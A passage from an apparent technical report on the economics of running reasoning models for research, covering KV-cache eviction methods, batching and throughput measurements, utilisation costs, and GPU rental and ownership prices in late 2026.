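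For Qwen3-32B on one H200, a reasonable starting cap is between 13 and about 27 concurrent requests. The cache can hold 13 requests at full length, or about 27 if they are at different stages. The cap is too high if the engine's logs show frequent preemptions, and too low if they show requests waiting while much of the cache is empty.

Evidence on the other settings comes mainly from Li and colleagues, who tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on RTX 4090, A6000 and 40-gigabyte A100 cards. An 8-bit cache made the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models faster with little loss of accuracy, but it ruined the 7-billion-parameter model's answers. Prefix caching helped the models with at least 14 billion parameters but slowed the smallest one.

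The 7-billion-parameter model ran at least as fast with 8-bit FP8 weights or a 4-bit format called GPTQ as with its original weights, though GPTQ lost accuracy on AIME. Two other 4-bit formats, AWQ and the one in the bitsandbytes library, kept the model's accuracy but halved throughput. A smaller file does not guarantee a cheaper trace, because the GPU has to unpack the weights before using them, and the speed of that step depends on the software.

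Speculative decoding guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them in a single pass. Li and colleagues tested a version that guesses by looking for repeated phrases. They report shorter running times but much lower throughput. These results are hard to reconcile, because producing the same amount of output in less time means higher throughput. A group should therefore time speculative decoding on a pilot before using it for a large job.

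### Deleting part of the cache

Recomputation and offloading both restore the full cache. Eviction deletes some of it permanently, so that a trace stops taking up more memory as it grows. Most methods work in three steps:

1. The user sets a budget, such as 1,024 tokens per trace, and a threshold somewhat above it.
2. When the cache reaches the threshold, the method scores the stored tokens, usually by how much attention recent tokens pay to them.
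3. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens, up to the budget, and deletes the keys and values of the rest.

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 tokens take 128 MiB of memory, while a full trace of 16,384 tokens takes 2 GiB. In principle, 16 times as many traces fit in the same memory if only 1,024 tokens of each are kept there. The full text of each trace is still saved, but the model can no longer refer back to the parts deleted from memory as it writes.

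The older methods differ mainly in how they choose which tokens to keep. StreamingLLM keeps the first few and the most recent ones. H2O ranks tokens by the total attention each has received so far. SnapKV counts only the attention from a short window of recent tokens, and R-KV also penalises tokens that resemble others in the cache, because reasoning traces are repetitive.

Several methods from 2026 change how much cache each part of the model, or each trace, may keep. *ReasonAlloc* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget unevenly. It measures in advance how much cache each layer needs, then shifts space between attention heads every 128 tokens. *GrowPage* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can increase the budget when a trace fills its allocation. It checks whether attention has recently spread over more of the earlier text. If so, it grants another block of 256 tokens, and otherwise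 it compresses the existing cache.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Crystal-KV* that final answers draw on a small part of the reasoning tokens. The model had returned to those tokens from time to time throughout the trace, but attended to others only briefly. Their method therefore scores each token by how often and how recently the model has attended to it, and evicts those with the lowest scores.

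### Why the reported speed-ups disagree

| Method | Throughput relative to full cache | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal-KV | 7.57 times, on average | Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
| ReasonAlloc | 5.52 times, at most | 8-billion-parameter model, one RTX 4090, 16,000-token outputs |
| GrowPage | 1.60 to 1.64 times, on average | Two 8-billion-parameter models, one 80-gigabyte A100, compared with vLLM |
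| KvLLM | 1.13 times, on average | Restricted memory, compared with a small version of vLLM |
| SnapKV | 0.89 times | The same small version of vLLM, batch size 128 |

The last two rows come from *Kara* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They used nano-vLLM, a compact engine that keeps vLLM's main mechanisms, including PagedAttention and continuous batching. SnapKV let the engine run more traces at once, but throughput fell by an average of 11.15% at batch size 128. At batch size 256, it fell 13%, from 2,943 to 2,556 tokens per second.

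The loss comes from how often SnapKV compresses. Methods of this kind commonly set the threshold for compression 128 or 256 tokens above the budget. With a gap of 128, each trace needs compressing once every 128 tokens, so a batch of 128 traces averages one compression per decode step and a batch of 256 averages two. The extra work can outweigh the benefit of the larger batch. Shen and colleagues' method, Kara, compresses only recently generated text, on a fixed schedule. Their KvLLM engine, which uses Kara, reached 3,392 tokens per second at batch size 256.

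ReasonAlloc's much larger figure depends on the card having little memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 of the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes, which left room for only two full-cache requests of 16,000 tokens. With a cache budget of 1,024 tokens, eight requests fit. Throughput rose from 39.66 to 218.82 tokens per second, mostly because the batch size quadrupled. An 80-gigabyte card would have room for about 26 full-cache requests without eviction, so eviction would raise throughput much less.

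The baseline also looks slow. It generated a combined 39.66 tokens per second for two requests, or about 20 decode steps a second, while the card's memory is fast enough to read the weights around 60 times a second. ReasonAlloc's advantage is in accuracy, and its uneven budget added almost no speed. In a test with shorter outputs, ReasonAlloc ran at 218.78 tokens per second, and R-KV, which uses an even budget, ran at 217.35.

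Ma and colleagues compared several eviction methods with vLLM on the same A100. R-KV, MorphKV and G-KV reached only 15 to 25% of vLLM's throughput, even with the largest batches that fit in memory. The code for these methods lacked the serving features that make vLLM fast. An eviction method can therefore be several times faster than a basic full-cache program and still be far slower than the software a group would otherwise use. Ma and colleagues have an interest in making rival methods look worse, but their full-cache results on vLLM and nano-vLLM were within about 6% of each other, so the baseline seems sound.

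Crystal-KV's figure needs the same check against vLLM before a group relies on it. Wang and colleagues report at most a 1.24-fold improvement in response time, which suggests that most of their throughput gain also comes from larger batches.

### What eviction does to the answers

GrowPage's average accuracy across five benchmarks was 0.5 percentage points below vLLM's for one model and 1.2 points below for the other. ReasonAlloc's results varied more, and a budget that suits one model may greatly reduce another's accuracy. At the 1,024-token budget used for its headline speed-up, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 49.2% on AIME, compared with 50.4% with the full cache. At the same budget, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 65.8% to 44.2%, and it needed a budget of about 3,000 tokens to recover.

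Wang and colleagues claim that Crystal-KV reached 105% of full-cache accuracy on complex tasks with a tenth of the cache. Eviction could plausibly help by removing misleading text, but the result needs independent replication.

*Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of older methods. It tests them on eight reasoning benchmarks with cache budgets of 128 to 512 tokens. For reasoning models, H2O and a version of SnapKV adapted to long outputs did best, and the SnapKV version sometimes matched the full cache.

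Their ranking conflicts with ReasonAlloc's. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a budget of 512 tokens:

| | *Hold Onto That Thought* | *ReasonAlloc* |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 46% | 89.2% |
| SnapKV | 41% | 63.6% |
| R-KV | 2% | 76.5% |

Different output limits account for much of the gap in the first row. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues stopped most outputs at 2,048 tokens, while the ReasonAlloc tests allowed 16,384. The limits don't explain why SnapKV and R-KV swapped ranks. The two groups used different versions of SnapKV, and Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues wrote their own implementation of R-KV for their test library, so differences in code may matter as much as differences in method. Ma and colleagues measured 84.7% for R-KV on the same model and benchmark, with a budget they chose for that dataset, so the 2%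 result looks like an outlier.

The short limit also weakens the favorable result for SnapKV. A 512-token budget keeps at least a quarter of a 2,048-token output but only 3% of a 17,000-token trace. A separate test with a 1,024-token budget is somewhat more reassuring, because the SnapKV version kept its lead at most of the longer limits.

They also found that small cache budgets often made reasoning models write more, sometimes repeating themselves without reaching an answer. On MATH-500, the Llama model's mean output rose from 1,727 tokens with the full cache to 2,001 with the KNorm method, and the increase would probably have been larger without the 2,048-token limit. A method that produces tokens 10% faster but makes traces 15% longer raises the cost of each trace.

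### What a small group can use today

Standard vLLM provides continuous batching, PagedAttention, prefix caching and recovery by recomputation. It also supports 8-bit caches, the weight formats that Li and colleagues tested, and speculative decoding from repeated phrases. A group can turn all of these on or off without writing serving code.

Groups that want to offload cache can use LMCache with vLLM or HiCache with SGLang. Neither improved throughput on the olympiad problems, and both runs used over 1,100 GiB of server memory. These tools make more sense when many requests reuse the same long text, as an agent's successive calls do, than for traces that the model writes once.

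Everything else here is closer to research code. Stint modifies a specific vLLM version, so a group that adopted it might have to give up support for newer models. KvLLM and GrowPage run on nano-vLLM. The January 2026 version of *Crystal-KV* has a placeholder instead of a link to its code. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues released a library, based on NVIDIA's kvpress, that suits experiments on how eviction changes reasoning. In their speed test, every eviction method was slower than the full cache, which produced 30.7 tokens per second, so the library isn't a way to save money.

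A simpler remedy for a group that keeps running out of memory is to cap the number of running requests, use 8-bit weights after checking their effect, or split the model across a second GPU. A group with access to a larger server can also choose a model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose developer trained it to work with a small cache.

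## From tokens per second to dollars per million tokens

To compare a GPU's hourly price with an API's price per token, a group needs to know how many tokens its GPUs produce in an hour:

cost per million tokens = price per GPU-hour × number of GPUs × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × throughput)

Throughput means output tokens per second, summed over all the GPUs. If eight GPUs at $4 an hour each produce 4,100 tokens per second, a million tokens cost 4 × 8 × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × 4,100) = $2.17. Verma assumes the $4 rate for an H100. Applying it to every card makes throughput figures easy to compare, though actual rental prices vary with the card and the date.

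The price and the number of GPUs are known before a job starts, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the throughput. Throughput should be averaged over every hour the group pays for, including the time the engine spends loading weights. In one of Verma's tests, a server starting Qwen3-8B for the first time took 139 seconds from local storage and 201 seconds from a shared network drive. The local storage delivered only 130 megabytes per second. At that speed, the 865 gigabytes of DeepSeek V4 Pro would take nearly two hours to load while eight GPUs sat idle, so checking the disk's speed before renting a large node is worthwhile.

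### Why a larger batch lowers the cost

To produce one token for one trace, the GPU reads every weight and does about two arithmetic operations with each. An H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second and do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Reading Qwen3-32B's 65.6 gigabytes of weights therefore takes 13.7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of the step.

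Adding a second trace to the batch doesn't require another read of the weights, so its token adds almost no time. At 16 bits, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long when the batch has about 206 traces (990 ÷ 4.8). That number doesn't depend on the size of the model, because a larger model increases both times by the same factor.

Verma measured the effect of batching with Qwen3-8B on one H100, using outputs of up to 256 tokens. Processing one request at a time produced 140 tokens per second, at a cost of $7.96 per million tokens. Batches of 128 produced 10,230 tokens per second, and each batch took about 50% longer than a single request. Continuous batching raised throughput to 17,686 tokens per second and cut the cost to $0.063 per million tokens, a 127-fold reduction from the unbatched cost.

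It is easy to miss some of that saving. Many researchers run models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which suits experiments but was not built for serving. On a similar workload, Verma got 24 tokens per second from Transformers with one prompt at a time, 654 with batches of 32, and 13,393 from vLLM. At $4 an hour, those speeds work out to $46, $1.70 and $0.08 per million tokens. A group that runs its prompts one at a time in Transformers will probably conclude that self-hosting is too expensive.

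### How long traces limit the saving

The GPU reads each trace's KV cache separately, so that part of the work grows with the batch. If the average running trace is halfway to 17,089 tokens, its cache in Qwen3-32B takes 2.24 gigabytes. Memory bandwidth then limits throughput on an H200 to:

batch size × 4,800 ÷ (65.6 + 2.24 × batch size)

| Traces in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second, at most | Cost per million at $4 an hour |
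|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 GB | 71 | $15.70 |
| 4 | 75 GB | 257 | $4.31 |
| 13 | 95 GB | 659 | $1.69 |
| 27 | 126 GB | 1,028 | $1.08 |
| 100 (does not fit) | 290 GB | 1,658 | $0.67 |

The card runs out of memory at a batch of about 27 traces. More memory would lower the cost, but each increase would help less as cache reads came to take up most of each step. Even an unlimited batch could not bring the cost below about $0.52 per million tokens.

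The same H200 could hold many more short requests, about 300 with 512-token prompts and 256-token outputs. Arithmetic would then limit throughput to about 5,000 tokens per second, or $0.22 per million tokens, because the GPU has to process two prompt tokens for every output token. By this estimate, a token in a long trace costs about five times as much as a token in a short reply from the same model on the same GPU.

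The batch shrinks in the same way on other models. Verma's engine reported room for 245,088 tokens of cache with Qwen3-14B on one H100, enough for 119 sequences of 2,048 tokens but only seven of 32,768.

A model that needs less cache memory per sequence can run a larger batch. On the same card and memory setting, the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B had room for 52 sequences of 16,000 tokens, compared with 13 for Qwen3-8B. Verma did not time decoding separately, so we can't conclude that Qwen3.5-9B's tokens are four times cheaper. Qwen3-8B was faster in a test that consisted mostly of prompt processing, reaching up to 180,000 tokens per second, but that rate would need about three times the peak arithmetic throughput of an H100. The engine was probably reusing cached prompts, so the test is weak evidence of either model's speed.

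### What an idle GPU costs

All these figures assume that requests are always waiting. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured what happens when they are not. The experiment used vLLM on H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory, which rented for $6.98 an hour each on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It covered three models at 16-bit and 8-bit (FP8) precision:

- Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model
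- Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token
- Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model that uses 12.9 billion of 46.7 billion and ran on two GPUs

Patil tested each of the six setups at seven average request rates, from one to 200 per second, for a total of 42 runs. Every request had 512 random input tokens and 256 output tokens. After 100 warm-up requests, Patil timed 500 more and divided the rent by the number of output tokens, excluding input tokens.

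The cost ranged from $0.21 per million tokens, for Qwen3-30B-A3B in FP8 under heavy load, to $15.25 for 16-bit Mixtral at one request per second. Part of that range comes from comparing different models, one of which needs two GPUs. The results for 16-bit Llama show the effect of load alone:

| Requests per second | Cost per million tokens | Multiple of the lowest cost | Median wait for first token |
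|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4 | 0.04 s |
| 5 | $1.54 | 5.0 | 0.04 s |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5 | 0.05 s |
| 25 | $0.37 | 1.18 | 0.11 s |
| 50 | $0.32 | 1.02 | 0.42 s |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.00 | 2.6 s |
| 200 | $0.31 | 1.00 | 3.7 s |

At one request per second, the six setups cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much per token as they did at full load. Patil calls this ratio the underutilisation penalty. It equals one divided by utilisation, which is achieved throughput as a share of the setup's maximum throughput. More than 15 public cost calculators either rely on the user's guess at utilisation or set it to 100%, so they can make self-hosting look far cheaper than it is.

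The 36.3 penalty largely reflects the chosen request rate and output length. One request per second with 256 output tokens produces about 256 tokens per second on any model that can keep up, so the penalty is peak throughput divided by about 256. At one request every ten seconds, it would be about 363. The experiment adds the peak throughput for each setup and the load needed to approach it. For Llama, 25 requests per second were enough to get within 18% of the lowest cost.

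Across three repeats at each of four request rates, the cost of 8-bit Llama varied by at most 0.31%. Making arrivals burstier changed the cost of 8-bit Qwen by less than 1%. But in a live test where traffic rose and fell between one and 50 requests per second over an hour, even the cheapest minute cost about 4.5 to 12 times the lowest cost for the same setup. Patil attributes this to idle spells within the averaging window, but did not publish the minute-by-minute data.

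### FP8, older cards and extra GPUs

Using FP8 halves the bytes the GPU reads for each weight. On H100s, it helped the two mixture-of-experts models more than twice as much as the dense one:

| Model | Peak tokens per second, 16-bit | Peak tokens per second, FP8 | Gain | Lowest cost on H100 | Lowest cost on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6,238 | 8,155 | 31% | $0.31 → $0.24 | $0.35 → $0.41 |
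| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5,319 | 9,271 | 74% | $0.36 → $0.21 | $0.49 → $0.36 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (two GPUs) | 4,454 | 7,524 | 69% | $0.87 → $0.52 | $0.87 → – |

The last two columns show the change from 16-bit to FP8. Patil repeated the experiment on 80-gigabyte A100s at $3.67 an hour. The A100 has no circuits for FP8 arithmetic, so software has to emulate it. For dense Llama, the emulation added more time than the smaller weights saved, so FP8 raised the cost per token by 17%. FP8 still made Qwen 27% cheaper. Universities often have A100s, and a group that uses them should measure FP8's speed on a dense model before adopting it.

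An old card can also be good value. On the A100, 16-bit Llama tokens cost only 13% more than on the H100, and Mixtral tokens cost the same on both. These ratios depend on Azure's prices at the time, so a group with a different quote would need to recalculate them.

Doubling the number of A100s per copy of Mixtral, from two to four, raised throughput by only a third, so the cost per token rose by 50%. For short requests, extra GPUs mostly add communication between GPUs. For long traces, they also add room for cache, as the memory estimates for Qwen3-32B showed, so the best number of GPUs per copy may be higher.

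The number of active parameters doesn't predict cost well enough to replace measurement. Patil suggests budgeting by it because 8-bit Qwen, with 3 billion active parameters, was cheaper at full load than 8-bit Llama, with 8 billion. But the difference was only 12%, and at 16 bits Llama was cheaper. Verma compared the same Qwen model with Qwen3-4B, a dense model of similar active size, and the dense model was 2.8 times as fast on one H100.

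### What changes for a queue of offline work

Patil considers a company serving customers, who send requests whenever they like and want quick replies. When Patil required 99% of requests to start within 0.3 seconds and then produce tokens at a steady pace, costs were 13% to 91% above the minimum. A safety group collecting traces can avoid that extra cost because it doesn't need quick replies. It can also submit its whole job at once, which keeps the engine supplied with requests until the end.

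A research group's server sits idle while people debug or read the first results, and on nights when nobody has queued the next experiment. Suppose a group rents a server for a week and keeps it busy for 58 hours. Utilisation over the week is about 35%, and each token costs 2.9 times as much as it would if the group had returned the server when the job finished.

The other difference is length, which makes Patil's cost figures too low. An output of 256 tokens is about 1.5% of a 17,000-token trace. Patil also tested requests with 1,024 input and 4,096 output tokens on 8-bit Llama and Qwen. At high load these cost more than the standard requests, but less than requests with 4,096 input and 1,024 output tokens, which cost 3.2 to 3.7 times as much. Even 4,096 output tokens is short for a hard problem.

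### Measured throughput with long traces

The best long-output figures come from the ordinary vLLM runs that Shi and colleagues used as a baseline for Stint. Set beside short-output tests of the same models, at $4 per GPU-hour, they look like this:

| Model and source | Mean output | GPU | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Patil | 256 | H100 | 6,238 | $0.18 |
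| Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues | about 17,500 | H200 | about 960 | $1.15 |
| Qwen3-32B, Verma | about 230 | H100 | 2,236 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, Shi and colleagues | about 10,300 | H200 | 626 | $1.77 |
| Qwen3-32B, Shi and colleagues | about 18,200 | H200 | 512 | $2.17 |

All five rows use 16-bit weights. Throughput per GPU fell by a factor of 6.5 for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen at the longest outputs, even though the H200 has more memory and bandwidth than the H100, so the gap would be wider on equal cards. The gap also depends on which short-output test is used for comparison. Verma's 17,686 tokens per second for Qwen3-8B is nearly three times Patil's figure for Llama, a model of about the same size, partly because Verma's prompts were shorter.

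Some of the drop comes from the slow last requests, which Shi and colleagues include in their throughput figures. The olympiad run lasted only about half an hour. Each pair of H200s produced about 1,025 tokens per second at a median of 38 milliseconds per token, so on average about 39 traces were running per pair, although there was room for about 84 traces at half their final length.

With thousands of prompts waiting, a group would keep the batch fuller. If all 84 traces kept up the 38-millisecond pace, the eight GPUs would produce about 8,800 tokens per second. That is optimistic, because larger batches slow each step and very long traces take up more than their share of memory. For the reference job's 850 million output tokens, the two rates give:

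| Throughput on eight H200s | Time | GPU-hours | Cost per million at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,100 tokens per second (measured) | 58 hours | 461 | $2.17 |
| 8,800 tokens per second (optimistic estimate) | 27 hours | 215 | $1.01 |

A group could find where its own job falls in this range by running a pilot with a full queue. vLLM reports its output rate while it runs, and Patil's free tool, vllm-cost-meter, converts that rate into a live cost per million tokens.

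A separate test also supports the idea that a fuller machine would do better. Shi and colleagues ran Stint on four H200s instead of eight, with requests arriving at the same rate. Throughput per GPU rose from 963 to 1,198 tokens per second on AIME problems and from 649 to 823 on programming tasks. The four cards shared one copy of the model instead of holding two copies on two cards each, and there were slightly fewer programming tasks, so the number of GPUs wasn't the only difference. Still, a group that can wait longer should consider renting fewer GPUs for more hours, which may cut the cost per token by about a fifth.

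### Why a provider's tokens can cost less on the same chip

A company that sells tokens also pays for GPUs by the hour, but its first advantage is that many customers share each machine. Suppose ten customers each send five requests per second to their own copy of Llama. At Patil's prices, each pays $1.54 per million tokens. If all ten share one GPU, it receives 50 requests per second and the cost falls to $0.32 per million. Patil did not model this sharing, but the lower cost follows from the measured curve. Several research groups could share a server in the same way if they use the same model.

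Providers have a further advantage when serving large mixture-of-experts models. One node of eight H200s can hold roughly 370 full-length traces. At that batch size, each of the 384 experts in a layer of DeepSeek V4 Pro processes an average of about six tokens per step, so the GPU reads the expert's weights to do very little computation. With 10,000 traces in the batch, the same read would serve an average of 156 tokens.

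No single node can hold that many long traces, so providers spread one copy of the model over dozens of GPUs or more. Each GPU stores only a few experts per layer, which leaves memory for cache. It receives the tokens routed to those experts from every trace in the system. This works only with enough traffic to fill the system and a fast network, because the GPUs exchange data at every layer.

Providers can also run prefill and decode on separate machines, with a batch size and number of GPUs suited to each phase. Long prompts then no longer interrupt traces that are already running. This setup is a poor fit for a small group with one server. Verma tried it on a single node, where the cache had to pass through ordinary memory between GPUs. Thirty short requests had not finished after six minutes, while a normal setup handled the same load in seconds. Separating the phases would also bring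 little benefit in a job where prompts make up only 3% of the tokens.

In March 2025, DeepSeek published a rare account of how it uses these methods in its own service. Over 24 hours, an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s, ran DeepSeek-V3 and R1. (The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between GPUs, made for export to China.) They received 608 billion input tokens, 56% of which were already cached, and produced 168 billion output tokens. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the day cost $87,072, or $0.52 per million output tokens, including the full cost of processing the prompts.

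The company spread each copy of the model over 144 GPUs for decoding and put two of each layer's selectable experts on every GPU. At night, when demand fell, it moved servers to research and training. Each decoding server averaged about 14,800 output tokens per second, or 1,850 per GPU. That is 3.6 times the rate per GPU in the olympiad run, which used newer GPUs and Qwen3-32B, a model with slightly fewer active parameters.

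Scale explains only part of that gap. R1's cache also takes about a quarter as much memory per token as Qwen3-32B's, and the average output token in DeepSeek's service followed about 5,000 tokens of context, compared with about 8,500 for a half-finished olympiad trace. DeepSeek reported the figures itself, for a single day, and assumed the rent. They are now out of date as a guide to prices because both the GPUs and the models have changed. For newer hardware, the research firm SemiAnalysis publishes cost estimates as part of its nightly InferenceX benchmark. As Patil points out, the benchmark tests hardware vendors' reference setups, so a small group should expect lower throughput.

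A provider's advantage therefore depends on the model. A dense model such as Qwen3.8-27B has no experts to spread out, and a group with a long queue can keep its own GPU as busy as a provider's. With V4 Pro, even a full queue on one node gives each expert only a few tokens per step, and the group would need many more GPUs to raise that number.

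## What a GPU-hour costs to rent or own

The throughput comparisons above used a round figure of $4 per GPU-hour. In late November 2026, that was enough to rent an H100 from many providers, but an H200 cost between $5 and $7 an hour, and a B200, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, cost around $9.

### Rents in late 2026

| GPU | Market reading, 28 November | Nebius list price since 1 October | Large-cloud list price |
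|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | – | – | $3.67 (Azure) |
| H100 | $2.95 | $4.50 | $6.88 (AWS), $11.06 (Google) |
| H200 | $6.88 | $5.40 | – |
| B200 | $9.52 | $8.50 | – |
| B300 | $10.85 | $9.50 | – |

The market readings come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which calls them implied prices and does not name the index behind them. Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, raised its on-demand prices for these four cards by 17% to 21% on 1 October, Asianet Newsable reported. The AWS and Google prices are one-eighth of the hourly whole-server prices in Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026), which are $55.04 for AWS and $88.49 for Google. The Azure price is the one Patil used for the A100 tests.

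A recent market price for the A100 is harder to find. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a November median of $1.60 for a group of cards from 2020 to 2023 that includes the A100, H100 and H200. The A100 is one of the older cards in that group, so a small provider probably charges about that much for it. An available A100 may be hard to find. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74% in March. Ornn brokers GPU rentals and publishes a price index, so it has an interest in showing that old cards hold their value.

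The price gap between the H100 and the H200 is now wide enough to affect the choice of card. In the late-November readings, two H100s cost $5.90 an hour and one H200 cost $6.88. One copy of Qwen3-32B split across the two H100s leaves room for 17 full olympiad traces, compared with 13 on the H200. At Nebius's list prices, however, the two H100s cost $9.00 an hour and the H200 costs $5.40, so a group should get quotes for both.

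### Why the sources disagree

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for an hour on an H100, $2.74 and $3.53. Nebius's list price at the time was $4.50.

The $2.74 index is a volume-weighted average of prices for completed rentals from specialist GPU clouds. Customers who rent a lot can usually negotiate lower prices, which probably pulls the index down.

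The $3.53 figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. A provider with no GPUs available counts as much as one that rents out thousands, and customers may not have paid the advertised rates. The sample was provisional because EconoTimes published it before the week ended.

Nebius's $4.50 is one company's price for immediate GPU access with no commitment. Other providers charge more for guaranteed access. Westenberg reports in *Is Compute the New Oil?* that the price of Amazon's Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPUs for a fixed period, rose from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October.

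Longer commitments usually lower the rate. Ornn estimated in August that a one-year H100 contract cost 86% as much per hour as a one-month contract, and a three-year contract 68%. For the H200, the figures were 80% and 51%. These are analysts' estimates, so a provider may not offer the same terms. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines listed prices with surveys of contracts, which gives another price for the same card.

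Most rental deals are private, according to Interfax's Russian news report *Платts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*. Better public data may be coming. In December, S&P Global Energy launched daily US prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 under its Platts brand, but they are for subscribers.

A group that wants eight GPUs for three days has little bargaining power, so it should budget from list prices and use the indices to see which way the market is moving. List prices can be too low, though. Nebius's prices for the H200, B200 and B300 are below the market readings. A company changes its list price only occasionally, and in a rising market its cheaper cards may sell out first. Before budgeting at $5.40 for an H200, a group should check that Nebius has some available.

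### The rise during 2026

During the first quarter, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), another Russian press report. Blackwell rents recovered first. Tunguz reported that the B200 rose on Ornn's index from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, and that its premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80. The H100 followed, and Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in May that its rent had risen 63% in a month.

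Every GPU in Ornn's series cost more to rent than in January, according to *Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026), published on 23 October on the site of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Asianet Newsable reports increases of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200, about 65% for the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card and 35% for the H100.

The Russian report gives different figures for the same period, including 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100. These appear to come from another of Sternstein's charts, which compares rents with what they would be if each card had lost value steadily over six years, rather than with rents in January. Sternstein's gaps and the Russian report's figures both range from 9% to 143%.

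Ornn's figures need some caution too. An a16z fund led Ornn's $33 million seed round in June, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, so a16z publicised a rise measured by a company it has a stake in. Silicon Data, a rival that collects prices from around 100 sources and doesn't broker rentals, found a similar rise for the H100, from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. But its B200 price rose only from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Much of the disagreement is about the starting point, because Ornn's B200 price during the slump was less than half of Silicon Data's.

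Demand is the most likely cause of the rise. By April, customers had booked all the GPU capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Tunguz links the jumps in B200 rents to major model releases, but developers release models so often that some releases would coincide with price rises by chance.

The late-November B200 reading of $9.52 per GPU-hour is plausible but looks high. The same set of readings puts the H200 at $6.88, about 5% above an Ornn transaction price of $6.53 from around that time. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that transaction price, along with a SemiAnalysis finding that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rental rates for smaller customers from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Nebius's $8.50 is also fairly close to the B200 reading.

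The reading fits less well with the October data. A 23% fall to $2.31 implies that the B200 cost about $3 in January. A 120% rise from there would put it at $6.60 in late October, and it would then have had to rise by another 44% in five weeks. Over the same month, SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell by 10%, according to tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. A budget of $8.50 to $10 per B200-hour is reasonable until a group has a quote.

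Rents may also fall in 2027. Sen reports that Anthropic does not plan to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and that SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour. A small group won't rent from that cluster directly, but other providers may have to lower their prices in response. A group whose H200 job isn't urgent could wait and get new quotes then.

### What an owned server costs per hour

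The hourly cost of owning depends mostly on how many hours the server works:

cost per GPU-hour in use = (purchase price ÷ years of service + yearly hosting + yearly electricity) ÷ (number of GPUs × 8,760 × share of hours in use)

There are 8,760 hours in a year. Laurent (2026), in *Data Center GPU Prices*, puts an eight-GPU H100 server at $250,000 to $320,000 as of August. The example uses $300,000 and makes these assumptions:

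- The server lasts five years and has no resale value.
- It draws 10 kilowatts when working and 3 when idle, and cooling adds 40%.
- Electricity costs $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, which Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, give as the average for US businesses.
- Rack space, networking and repairs cost $20,000 a year.

| | In use 20% of the time | In use 80% of the time |
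|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per year | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Hosting and repairs | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Electricity, including cooling | $6,475 | $12,656 |
| Total per year | $86,475 | $92,656 |
| GPU-hours in use | 14,016 | 56,064 |
| Cost per GPU-hour in use | $6.17 | $1.65 |

Raising use from 20% to 80% adds only 7% to the yearly bill, because most of the money goes on the machine itself. For each GPU-hour it used, the group would pay about twice the late-November H100 rent of $2.95 at 20% use, and a little over half that rent at 80%. Owning becomes cheaper than renting at $2.95 once the server is in use for about 43% of all hours, and cheaper than Nebius's $4.50 at about 28%. Office hours make up only 24% of the week, so an owned server needs a queue of jobs that runs overnight to be cheaper than renting at either price.

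A GPU's service life affects its hourly cost almost as much as its hours of use. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* recounts that large cloud companies write off their GPUs over five or six years, while the investor Michael Burry has argued that they become obsolete in two or three. With a three-year life, the cost at 80% use rises from $1.65 to $2.37. The A100 has lasted much longer. CoreWeave, another GPU cloud, signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the card's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. That is good evidence that cloud companies can still rent out old cards, but a research group also needs its card to run the models it wants to study.

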